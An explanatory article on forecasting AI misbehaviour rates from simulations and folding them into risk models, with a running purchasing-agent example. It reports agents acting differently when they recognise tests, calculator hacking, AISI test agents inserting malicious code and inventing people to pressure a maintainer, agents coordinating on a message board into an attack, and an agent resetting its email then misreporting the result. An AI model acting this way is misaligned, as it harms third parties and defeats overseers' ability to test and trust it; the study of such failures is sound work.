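The replay was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. For types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of the 13 (54%). Across all behaviours that changed this much, including those the usual tests don't cover, the replay was right 84% of the time.

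Before a release, however, nobody knows which rates will change by that much, so it is more useful to check how often the replay was right when it predicted a large change. Based on the published rates for forbidden content, it predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them.

Changes are easier to forecast than levels because some errors affect both models equally. For harassment, the replay gave about 37 cases per 100,000 for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56 and 63. Both estimates were far too low, but the replay correctly predicted little change. The purchasing company could likewise use its simulator to compare, for example, two payment controls, even if it doesn't trust the 0.075% estimate.

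Williams and colleagues also used an automated audit to search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Run on a replay for GPT-5.1, the audit would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds. If the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times, this result rules out, at the 95% level, new kinds that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. That is a strong assumption, because the only evidence that the audit works is that it detected one fairly common behaviour.

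### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate in the second replay) × (rate in the second replay / real rate)

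The first ratio compares two replays that differ only in their conversations, so it measures the effect of the conversation mix. The second compares the same model on the same kind of traffic inside and outside the replay, so it measures the effect of the environment. These effects can partly cancel. If the conversation mix doubled an otherwise accurate forecast and the environment divided it by six, the forecast would be a third of the actual rate.

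The largest errors came mainly from the environment. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software used in ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, even though these replays used the real model and real users' messages. OpenAI can fix that cause, but a simulation built from scratch may be less accurate. The purchasing company, for example, also has to invent the suppliers, the bank and the staff for its simulator.

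The mix of conversations mattered less, but it also changed over time. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during deployment may explain part of this weekly variation. The researchers suggest replaying the most recent conversations, which also supports giving any simulated estimate an expiry date.

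No replay of this size can measure very rare events. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

### Forecasts without private data

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, the researchers could also use WildChat to predict correctly which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

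That is better than one might expect from two-year-old conversations. It helps that they came from ChatGPT, the product whose rates the researchers were forecasting. They may represent other companies' users less well. Outside testers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception and similar behaviour. Without it, the average error for those behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

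### Replaying agents that use tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than the text of the conversation, but replaying an agent's work also requires the files it edits and the services it contacts, which will have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, so the researchers had a second language model write the response to each tool call.

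One test of this method used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulating model had access to the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only network services. A third model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the two apart.

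A simulation can look real and still produce the wrong rate, because the judge may miss the one detail that leads an agent to misbehave. The judge and the simulator also both ran on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might have noticed more. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, which is more reassuring than the simulation looking real, though OpenAI describes the rates as only just within the margin of error. The study also includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting but doesn't compare them with what that model did later.

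The record of the original session helps only as long as the new model acts roughly as the old one did. With 40 purchasing agents, one different decision on Monday could change what the others see for the rest of the week, and the record would soon be of little use.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a simulated rate wrong even if the scenario mix and the tools are right. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model judged whether each record came from a test or from real use. Other graders checked whether the model, in its reasoning, said it was being tested for alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) or considered how people might be overseeing it.

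| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model says it is being tested for alignment | 0.018% | within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84% to 76% |

Traditional tests were easy to recognise, often from simple features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that the judge mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

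The first row shows that a model can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but not that it does so unprompted during its work, or that it then behaves differently. Such a change in behaviour can have a very large effect on a rate. Suppose a model recognises 96% of test runs and never causes the event in them, but causes it in 5% of the runs it takes to be real. The simulated rate is 0.04 × 5%, or 0.2%. If the model mistakes 5% of real runs for tests, the real-world rate is 0.95 × 5%, or 4.75%, about 24 times higher.

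Newer models seem to suspect tests more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reported on this and related trends on 2 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without concluding that it is, so the 24-fold gap in the example is not an estimate for this model.

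Counting only the runs in which the model never mentions a test may still give a biased rate, because those runs may differ from the others in other ways, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Counts from real use may become less reliable too. In the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's graders need to read a model's reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. If that reasoning becomes less revealing, the counts before and after a release could agree and both be too low.

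### Rebuilding incidents that really happened

Researchers can also connect simulation with deployment by starting from known accidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that does this. It collected 253 public reports of incidents involving AI agents, such as a coding agent deleting a company's live database. For 96 of those incidents, it built 108 offline replications, each meant to contain the hazard reported as the cause. Nearly all had a control version without that hazard. The reported harm occurred in 96 of the 108 replications, or 89%.

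This 89% is the share of replications that succeeded, not the share of runs. Five current models ran each replication three times, and a replication counted as a success if even one of the 15 runs was harmful. A harm that occurs in 5% of runs would meet that standard more than half the time. Even so, only 57 replications succeeded in the main runs. Another 23 succeeded only with older or weaker models, and the last 16 after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the report had left out.

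The harm rates per run are more useful. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. This is good evidence that the hazards cause the harm. But the rates give only the middle term of a risk model, the chance of harm once the hazard is present. They don't measure how often agents encounter the hazard.

Incident reports cannot be used to estimate the frequency of hazards, because they omit the tasks on which an agent deleted nothing. They also favour newsworthy accidents. The frequency of hazards probably matters more here than the choice of model. Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models accounted for 2%.

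Wang and colleagues also checked how much the results depend on who builds the simulation. A second builder recreated 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. With the same model, harm occurred in 11 of 33 runs (33%) of the first versions and 11 of 30 runs (37%) of the second. But only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same outcome in both versions, recurring or not. An average over many scenarios can therefore be fairly stable even when the result for any one scenario depends on details that the builder had to guess.

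The software around the model made less difference in a small test. On replications of ten destructive incidents, two commercial coding agents each caused harm in 3 of 30 runs. With the researchers' own software, the same models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 runs. Nearly all of that harm came from one incident, so the similar totals are weak evidence about the effect of the software in the other nine.

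### Ten test runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, but they had access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

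Ten in 122 is 8.2%, but AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is outside its tests. The test conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules.

The 8.2% also depends on how many times AISI ran each model. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, so its rate was 21%. The other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs in total. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

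The denominator is also a problem, because AISI examined these 122 runs in response to a security alarm during one of them. If it had carried out another 20 similar tests of the same size without an incident, the combined rate would be 0.4%. Counting only the runs around an incident, and leaving out tests without one, will overestimate the rate.

AISI researchers later recreated the situation in simulation, with 100 scenarios and no connection to real systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

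Mythos 5 had a far higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol both in the simulation and on the live internet, but its simulated and live rates differed. It delivered malicious code in 60% of simulated runs, while it took unauthorised actions of any kind in 21% of live runs. One likely reason is that each simulated run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and an agent has most reason to look for a way around the rules after such failures.

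Awareness of the simulation may have raised or lowered these attack rates. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could be hurt. Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether better behavior or greater suspicion explains the lower rate.

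The researchers recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model says that everything is simulated. They base this on a replay of the original incident, in which Mythos 5 had described a real maintainer as part of the exercise. As they added more evidence that the maintainer was real, up to 16 pieces, Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it carried on with the attack in every sample.

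### Populations of agents

All of these comparisons concern one agent at a time, or agents that were not meant to interact. Simulations of whole societies often lack basic checks. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg's 2025 review of social simulations that use language models found that many studies relied only on people's judgement of whether the behaviour seemed believable. This is a weak test of a rate, because people could find a simulated customer believable even if it distorts the agents' success rates, as in the comparison that Caban reports.

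ROGUE-AI includes one attempt to recreate a real incident involving many agents. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate test environments, some of them on impossible tasks. About 1,200 used a message board that one agent had opened, and 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In the replication, 70 agents worked on an offline network, and half could not finish because their decryption key had gone to another agent. The agents had access to a shared message board but had not been told to use it. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for help. When a configuration file listed a read-only service instead of the board, no agent posted.

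The replication shows that agents with an impossible task will start to coordinate if they find a channel. The rate at which they did so cannot be compared with the real rate, because the researchers decided that half of the agents would be stuck and used a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The rest of the incident did not recur, because no agent that held a key opened the board and the researchers did not try to simulate the attack.

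Neither OpenAI's study nor ROGUE-AI nor AISI's investigations compare how often a population of agents causes harm in simulation with how often the same population does so in deployment. Such a comparison would need a forecast made beforehand for the same event and exposure unit. It would also need a deployed system that records uneventful weeks as well as accidents, and few companies have one yet.

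The purchasing company will have to make its own comparison, and it can again use more common events, such as an agent passing a payment to a member of staff. Bad payments are too rare, because at a probability of 0.075% a week the company would wait more than 25 years on average for one. If the simulated agents pass 2% of the 500 weekly payments to staff, the company should see about 100 cases in ten weeks, enough to estimate the real rate with a standard error of about 10% of that rate.

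A large difference between simulated rates and rates after deployment would show that the simulator is wrong somewhere. Agreement would be less informative, because a simulator can be right about common events and wrong about rare ones. In OpenAI's replay, the forecast rate of invented tool results was within 5% of the actual rate, but the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

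## Allowing for simulator error and for failures that never appeared

The purchasing company can't measure its simulator's error on bad payments before the agents start work, but it still has to decide how far to trust the estimate of 0.075% a week. It can allow for the error by widening the range around that estimate. This only helps with events that the simulator produces at the wrong rate, so failures that never appeared in any run need a separate estimate.

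### The discrepancy term

Scientists who predict physical processes with computer models have the same problem. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, treated the gap between model and reality as an unknown quantity to estimate, and illustrated the method with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, writes their model in a form equivalent to this:

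observed result = ρ × simulated result + discrepancy + measurement error

Here ρ is a constant that scales the simulator's output. The discrepancy is the systematic error that remains even with the simulator's best settings, and it can vary between situations, for example between routine weeks and outage weeks.

Leaving out the discrepancy means assuming it is zero. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) cites an example in which this made estimates of physical quantities biased and overconfident. More data would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

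Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate the discrepancy from real measurements, assuming that similar situations have similar discrepancies. This makes sense for a quantity such as wind speed, where a measurement at 10 metres per second helps estimate the discrepancy at 11. It is much less clear which weeks in a purchasing department count as similar.

Real data also can't always distinguish a wrong setting from a discrepancy. If the real agents made more bad payments than the simulated ones, the simulated suppliers might be too patient, or the simulator might be missing something. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that the method can produce unreasonable settings, although its predictions of real results are more robust. The company needs only the predictions, but it has no real bad payments to estimate the discrepancy from.

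### A factor of ten either way

A simpler version keeps only the scaling and treats it as uncertain:

real-world rate = simulated rate × B

Suppose past forecasts suggest that the real rate is within a factor of 10 of the simulated one, in either direction, 95% of the time. If the logarithm of B follows a normal distribution centred on zero, 95% of its values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, so

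standard deviation of ln B = ln(10) / 1.96 = 1.175

The company's estimate then has a median of 0.075% and a 95% interval from 0.0075% to 0.75%. Its mean is higher than its median:

mean = median × exp(1.175² / 2) ≈ 2 × median

The mean is therefore about 0.15%. It is higher than the median because a tenfold error upwards adds 0.675 percentage points, while a tenfold error downwards removes only 0.0675. The difference matters because the most the managers will accept, 0.1% a week, lies between the median and the mean. There is about a 40% chance that the true rate exceeds this limit.

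Chance variation in the 8 events adds little to this uncertainty. Leaving aside the routine weeks, its standard deviation is about 0.45 on the same logarithmic scale. The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard deviation is √(1.175² + 0.45²), or 1.26. This raises the factor of 10 to 12, and even a million more runs could reduce it only to 10.

The safety factor that Reid and colleagues suggest changes the estimate but doesn't give a range. With a factor of 3, the company would enter 0.225%. If the spread above is right, there would still be about a 17% chance that the true rate is higher.

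### Where the factor can come from

A record of past forecasts is the best source for estimating a simulator's error, but the typical error is a poor guide to the largest ones. OpenAI's replays of chat conversations had a median error of a factor of 1.5. A normal distribution fitted to that median would put 95% of errors within a factor of 3.3 and make an error of a factor of 21 almost impossible, yet one of the 60 forecasts was off by that much. It is more realistic to assume that 95% of errors fall within a factor of 10, which implies an error of a factor of 21 or more about once in 100 forecasts.

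Even a factor of 10 may be too small for the purchasing agents. Williams and colleagues forecast single replies to real users, but in the company's simulator errors can spread among 40 agents for a week, and the suppliers, bank and staff are also simulated.

The company could instead run a pilot and compare simulated and real rates for several common events, such as duplicate orders and blocked payments. Suppose the real rates of five such events are 0.5, 0.8, 1.5, 2 and 4 times the simulated ones. The typical ratio is 1.4, and the natural logarithms of the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.81. Five comparisons give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation. Allowing for this uncertainty, the 95% range for a sixth event is about 0.12 to 16 times the simulated rate. The range extends by a factor of nearly 12 on either side of the typical ratio, even though none of the five simulated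 rates was wrong by more than a factor of 4. It also assumes that the simulator is no less accurate for bad payments than for common events like duplicate orders.

Reid and colleagues place pilots third of four stages, after simple simulations and realistic tests in isolation, and before full deployment with monitoring. They recommend investigating any disagreement between stages before moving on. They also caution that people usually watch a pilot more closely than they will watch the final system, which can hide problems in how the agents coordinate. An estimate of B from a pilot can therefore be too small.

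Without forecasts or a pilot, the company has to ask people who know both the simulator and the purchasing department to choose the factor. They should not choose a small one just because the simulation looks lifelike. Reid and colleagues point out that as a simulation becomes more complex, it may look more like real systems in general but become harder to match to any particular one.

### Whether the result is a probability

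Multiplying the simulated rate by B treats the result as a probability. On this view, 0.075% is a probability conditional on the simulator, meaning that the event would occur in 0.075% of weeks if the real department worked exactly like the simulated one. B represents how much the two might differ. The result describes what the company knows, so it can be very uncertain and still be a legitimate probability.

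In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the starting state grow quickly, so forecasters run a model from many slightly different starting states and report how often each outcome occurs. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that this method requires a perfect model. If a nonlinear model differs even slightly in structure from the real system, its probabilities may be no more reliable than its single predictions.

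In their thought experiment, an all-knowing demon has two apprentices, neither of whom can measure the starting state exactly. One knows the true equations and can still give sound probabilities. The other has slightly wrong equations, and the resulting probabilities can be far from the truth. Knowing that the equations are wrong doesn't help this apprentice, who still can't tell which way to move the probabilities or by how much. *Laplace's Demon and Climate Change* (2013), by the same group, applies the argument to climate forecasts.

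A population of agents could have this problem near a threshold. In Wang's model of agents that authorise further agents, suppose each agent authorises 0.9 others on average in the simulator but 1.1 in reality. If each agent has a 0.00001 chance of causing harm itself, the total probability of harm is 0.01% in the simulator and 17.6% in reality. Widening the simulated figure by a factor of 10 would raise its upper bound to only 0.1%. An analyst who knew about the threshold could treat the 0.9 as uncertain instead, but this doesn't help with thresholds that nobody has identified.

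The philosopher Eric Winsberg and his co-authors reply that the argument would discredit most scientific modelling, including well-established results about the climate, because most useful scientific models are nonlinear and few are free of structural error. They also dispute that the mathematics supports the conclusion. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms. They claim only that model error limits probability forecasts if the model is structurally unstable, meaning that small changes to its equations can greatly change its behaviour. Nobody has established whether simulations of language-model agents are unstable in this sense.

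Weather forecasters use imperfect models, but they can check every day how often it rains after they forecast a 30% chance of rain. That record justifies trusting their probabilities despite their models' faults. The purchasing company has no such record for bad payments, so it should describe its factor of 10 as a judgement. It should also work out how large an error would change the decision. The estimate of 0.075% would reach the managers' limit if it rose by a third, so the simulation can't settle the decision under any plausible version of B. An estimate of 0.0001% would have to be too low by a factor of 1,000 to reach the limit, so the exact size of B would matter much less.

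### Finding hazards without rating them

Others would use simulation only to find hazards. Reid and colleagues prefer to explore rare failures through red teaming rather than repeated runs under normal conditions, and they warn that a tester who sees no failures should not conclude that there are none.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, use no probabilities. They study situations in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes inside a company in time to prevent serious harm. They argue that every stage of quantitative modelling fails for this risk because no established method divides the path to loss of control into measurable steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature.

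One analysis looked at who controls what in a generic AI company, based mainly on published safety frameworks and laws. One finding was that the published material named someone who could expand a model's deployment before an audit, but nobody who could cut it back. Running more simulated weeks would not reveal this kind of gap.

A list of hazards doesn't show which ones to fix first. A company that deploys its agents after reading the list has decided, at least implicitly, that the remaining hazards are unlikely enough to accept. The list also depends on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to find different hazards.

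The right approach depends partly on the event. Carlucci and colleagues accept that analysts can model cyberattacks quantitatively, because they can be broken into standard steps and decades of data exist on them. A bad payment is closer to a cyberattack, since it has known steps and leaves a record in the ledger. The purchasing company can reasonably estimate the rate of bad payments, and use hazard analysis to look for problems it has not defined as events.

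### The chance of a new kind of failure

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the probability of a known type of event that has not occurred, but it doesn't cover types of failure that nobody has listed. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that an unlisted type of failure will occur next week.

Suppose the company's testers read all 1,000 logs and sort every failure they find by type. Some types, such as duplicate orders, appear dozens of times. Five types appear only once, each in a different run.

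If we shuffle the 1,000 runs, the last one adds a new type only when it contains a type that appears in no other run. Five of the runs do, so the chance is 5 in 1,000. The next run, the 1,001st, should have nearly the same chance of adding a new type.

The algebra confirms this. Let p be the probability that a run contains a certain type. The chance that this type is missing from N runs and then appears in the next is p(1 − p)^N. Assuming that each run contains at most one type, adding this up over all types gives the chance of a new type in the next run:

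Σ p(1 − p)^N

The expected number of types that appear exactly once in N runs is Σ N × p(1 − p)^(N − 1). Dividing by N gives

Σ p(1 − p)^(N − 1)

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, which is close to 1 for rare types. This gives the Good-Turing estimate:

chance of a new type in the next run ≈ types seen once / number of runs = 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

If 0.5% is right, the chance of at least one new type in 50 weeks is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%.

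An estimate based on five types is rough, because chance variation in the count alone would allow anything from about 0.2% to 1.2%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of types, but that guarantee is far weaker. With 1,000 runs, the true value is within 16 percentage points of the estimate 95% of the time.

### Good-Turing in software testing

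Software testers use the same estimate in fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to try to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to a test of a widely used image library. Each type was a path, the sequence of steps the library's code followed for a given input. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, the chance had fallen below 1 in a million.

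The estimate was useful even though the test had found no crashes. Any input that crashed the library would have had to follow a new path, so the chance of a crash could be no higher than the chance of a new path. The purchasing company could try the same with sequences of agent actions, but the limit would be much looser because agents' actions vary far more than an image library's paths.

Böhme's estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and only while it keeps generating them in the same way. In one test, the inputs had reached 70.5% of the library's code after ten minutes, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had adapted its choice of inputs.

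### Deciding when to stop testing

Testers are likely to recalculate the estimate as they go and stop when it looks low enough, which biases it downwards. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit that remains valid however often testers check it.

Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose the testers want to show that the chance of a new type is below 1%. They start with an imaginary stake of 1. In a simple version, each run without a new type increases the stake by 0.5%, and each new type cuts it roughly in half. If the chance of a new type were 1% or more, these bets would not make money on average, and the stake would reach 20 at most one time in 20. The testers can therefore stop with 95% confidence when the stake reaches 20. That takes about 600 runs if no new type appears,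 and nearly 140 more for each new type along the way. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, because new types are common early in a test.

Li and colleagues tried this on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified the failures and software had grouped them into 538 types. Showing that the chance of a new type was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. When a cheaper grader did most of the labelling, the method needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. A 10% limit is also loose for a company that worries about events that happen in fewer than one week in 1,000.

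### What the 0.5% leaves out

The Good-Turing estimate applies to the mix of scenarios that the testers simulated. The company put an outage in 20% of its runs, but outages occur in only 1% of real weeks. If four of the five failures seen only once came from outage weeks and one from a supplier-change week, reweighting them to match the real shares reduces the estimate from 0.5% to about 0.04%. Li and colleagues extend their method in the same way, but the extension requires known weights.

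The estimate can also be too low because the runs share scenarios. Suppose 10 of the 50 scenarios each have their own failure type, which appears in 4 of that scenario's 20 runs. The 0.5% estimate leaves these types out because each appeared more than once. But together with the original five single failures, they mean that 45 of the 1,000 runs contain a type found in no other scenario. Before any weighting, the estimate for a week with a new scenario is therefore 4.5%, nine times as high.

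The estimate depends just as much on how a type is defined. If the testers decided that all five single failures were really "payment to the wrong supplier", that type would have appeared five times, and the estimate would fall to zero. Finer categories raise the estimate. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found this in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided situations very finely, about 95% of expected use fell into categories with fewer than five examples. Under a sensible rule from Li and colleagues, a failure counts as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it.

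None of this measures severity. The next new failure might be a misfiled invoice or the loss of the company's cash. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper bound on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could cause unlimited harm.

### Failures that appear only in live use

An estimate from simulated runs cannot include a failure that the simulator makes impossible. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for failures in a live setting. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with six agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual computers, and many tried to make the agents fail. The paper describes 11 cases in detail.

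In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a made-up password, then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually offered to reset its email account, and did so once the researcher agreed. The reset cut off the agent's access to its email, and the owner had to set it up again. The agent reported that the password was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

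This failure depended on an incomplete installation, a persistent outsider and an agent that could change its own email settings. A simulator with a working delete button would probably never have produced it, and its designer would have had no reason to leave the button out. In another case, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email but forwarded the whole email, including the number.

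Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures exist, not to estimate their rates. The 11 cases have no meaningful denominator, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and chose which cases to describe. In a 2026 column in Mint, the Indian government's chief economic adviser argues from the study that nobody can list all the ways such agents might fail, so those who want to deploy them widely should have to show that doing so is safe. The study supports the claim that nobody can list every failure, but it doesn't show how often unlisted failures would occur in ordinary use, which also affects how much testing to demand.

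The purchasing company should let its own staff and a few cooperative suppliers try to mislead the agents during the pilot, and add what they find to the simulator. It should count ordinary pilot weeks separately. Even ten ordinary weeks without a new type of failure would be compatible with one appearing in up to 26% of weeks, so a short pilot can't show that unknown failures are rare. The company can still limit the damage, for example by having its bank refuse payments above a daily total that no agent can change. That would cap daily losses from bad payments through that bank, including those caused by unforeseen failures.

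## Putting the estimate into a risk model

The purchasing company's risk model has three terms. The simulation supplies only one, the chance of a bad payment in each class of week. The company estimates from its records how many weeks of each class to expect in a year, and its finance team estimates the average loss from a bad payment at $50,000.

The conditional probabilities come from the 1,000 simulated weeks. Entering zero for routine weeks would treat their event rate as known exactly, so the company uses the mean of the Jeffreys distribution for each class of week. For k events in N runs, this mean is (k + 0.5)/(N + 1). The agents work all 52 weeks of the year.

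| Class of week | Weeks per year | Chance of a bad payment in such a week | Expected events per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 46.8 | 0.12% | 0.058 | $2,900 |
| Supplier change | 4.68 | 0.62% | 0.029 | $1,460 |
| Outage | 0.52 | 3.2% | 0.017 | $840 |
| All weeks | 52 | 0.20% | 0.10 | $5,200 |

The last column assumes one bad payment per bad week. The average of 0.20% a week is well above the weighted estimate of 0.075%. Over half of that average comes from routine weeks, which produced no events, and their contribution depends heavily on the prior. With a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the average would be 0.33% and the expected loss $8,500.

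### SaferAI's six steps

Most AI risk models get their probabilities from expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, sets out six steps and applies them to cyberattacks by people who use AI:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities, which the researchers cut down using history and plausibility.
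2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, which for now are mostly benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
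6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of total risk.

In step 5, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how likely the range is to contain the truth. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. An analyst fits a distribution to each set of answers. For amounts with no natural upper limit, the analyst uses a PERT distribution, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. The finance team's $50,000 could have come from a range of $15,000 to $145,000 with a most likely value of $35,000.

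Step 6 uses Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws one value from each distribution, calculates the resulting loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

Agent simulations could replace much of the judgement in step 5. An expert who estimates an attack step's success rate from a benchmark score has to assume a lot. Testers could instead run the attack many times on a copy of a company's network. But simulated runs can't show how many attackers there are, how often they will try, or how much a successful attack costs the victim.

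SaferAI also tried using language models in place of human experts. These estimates are cheaper but are still judgements, not counts. Jackson and colleagues see a risk of circularity in using language models to assess the risks of similar models.

Step 3 is useful to the purchasing company too, because its staff also make mistakes. If they made one such payment in the past ten years, their rate of 0.1 a year is about the same as the agents' expected rate, and switching to agents would add almost nothing to the risk. (One payment in ten years is weak evidence, compatible with anything from 0.003 to 0.56 a year.)

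### Counting a safeguard twice

The simulated payment system blocked 24 of 32 attempted payments (75%) and let 8 through. Suppose an analyst doesn't know this and adds a branch to the risk model for the payment control, with a 25% chance of failure. The weekly probability falls from 0.20% to 0.05%, below the 0.1% that the managers will accept. But the 8 events are payments that the control failed to stop, so the analyst has counted the control's effect twice.

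The company can enter the rate of executed payments and leave out the branch for the control, or enter the rate of attempted payments and keep that branch. Using attempts makes sense if the real control differs from the simulated one. SaferAI avoids double counting by leaving out any step whose ways of failing are already included in an earlier step.

A safeguard outside the simulation, such as the bank's own checks, can have its own branch, but its failure rate needs evidence. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a made-up example in which failures led to harm in 12 of 40 tests without a control and 1 of 80 with it, which suggests that the control prevents 96% of the harm. Dividing the upper confidence limit with the control by the lower limit without it leaves 41% of the harm, so a more cautious estimate is that the control prevents 59%. The tests should also use payments that got past the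 earlier safeguards, since these are probably harder to catch.

### Failures with a common cause

If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, multiplying those rates gives a 2% chance that both fail. Srivastava notes that without evidence of independence, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. If both safeguards are agents built on the same model, the upper half of that range is more plausible than the lower.

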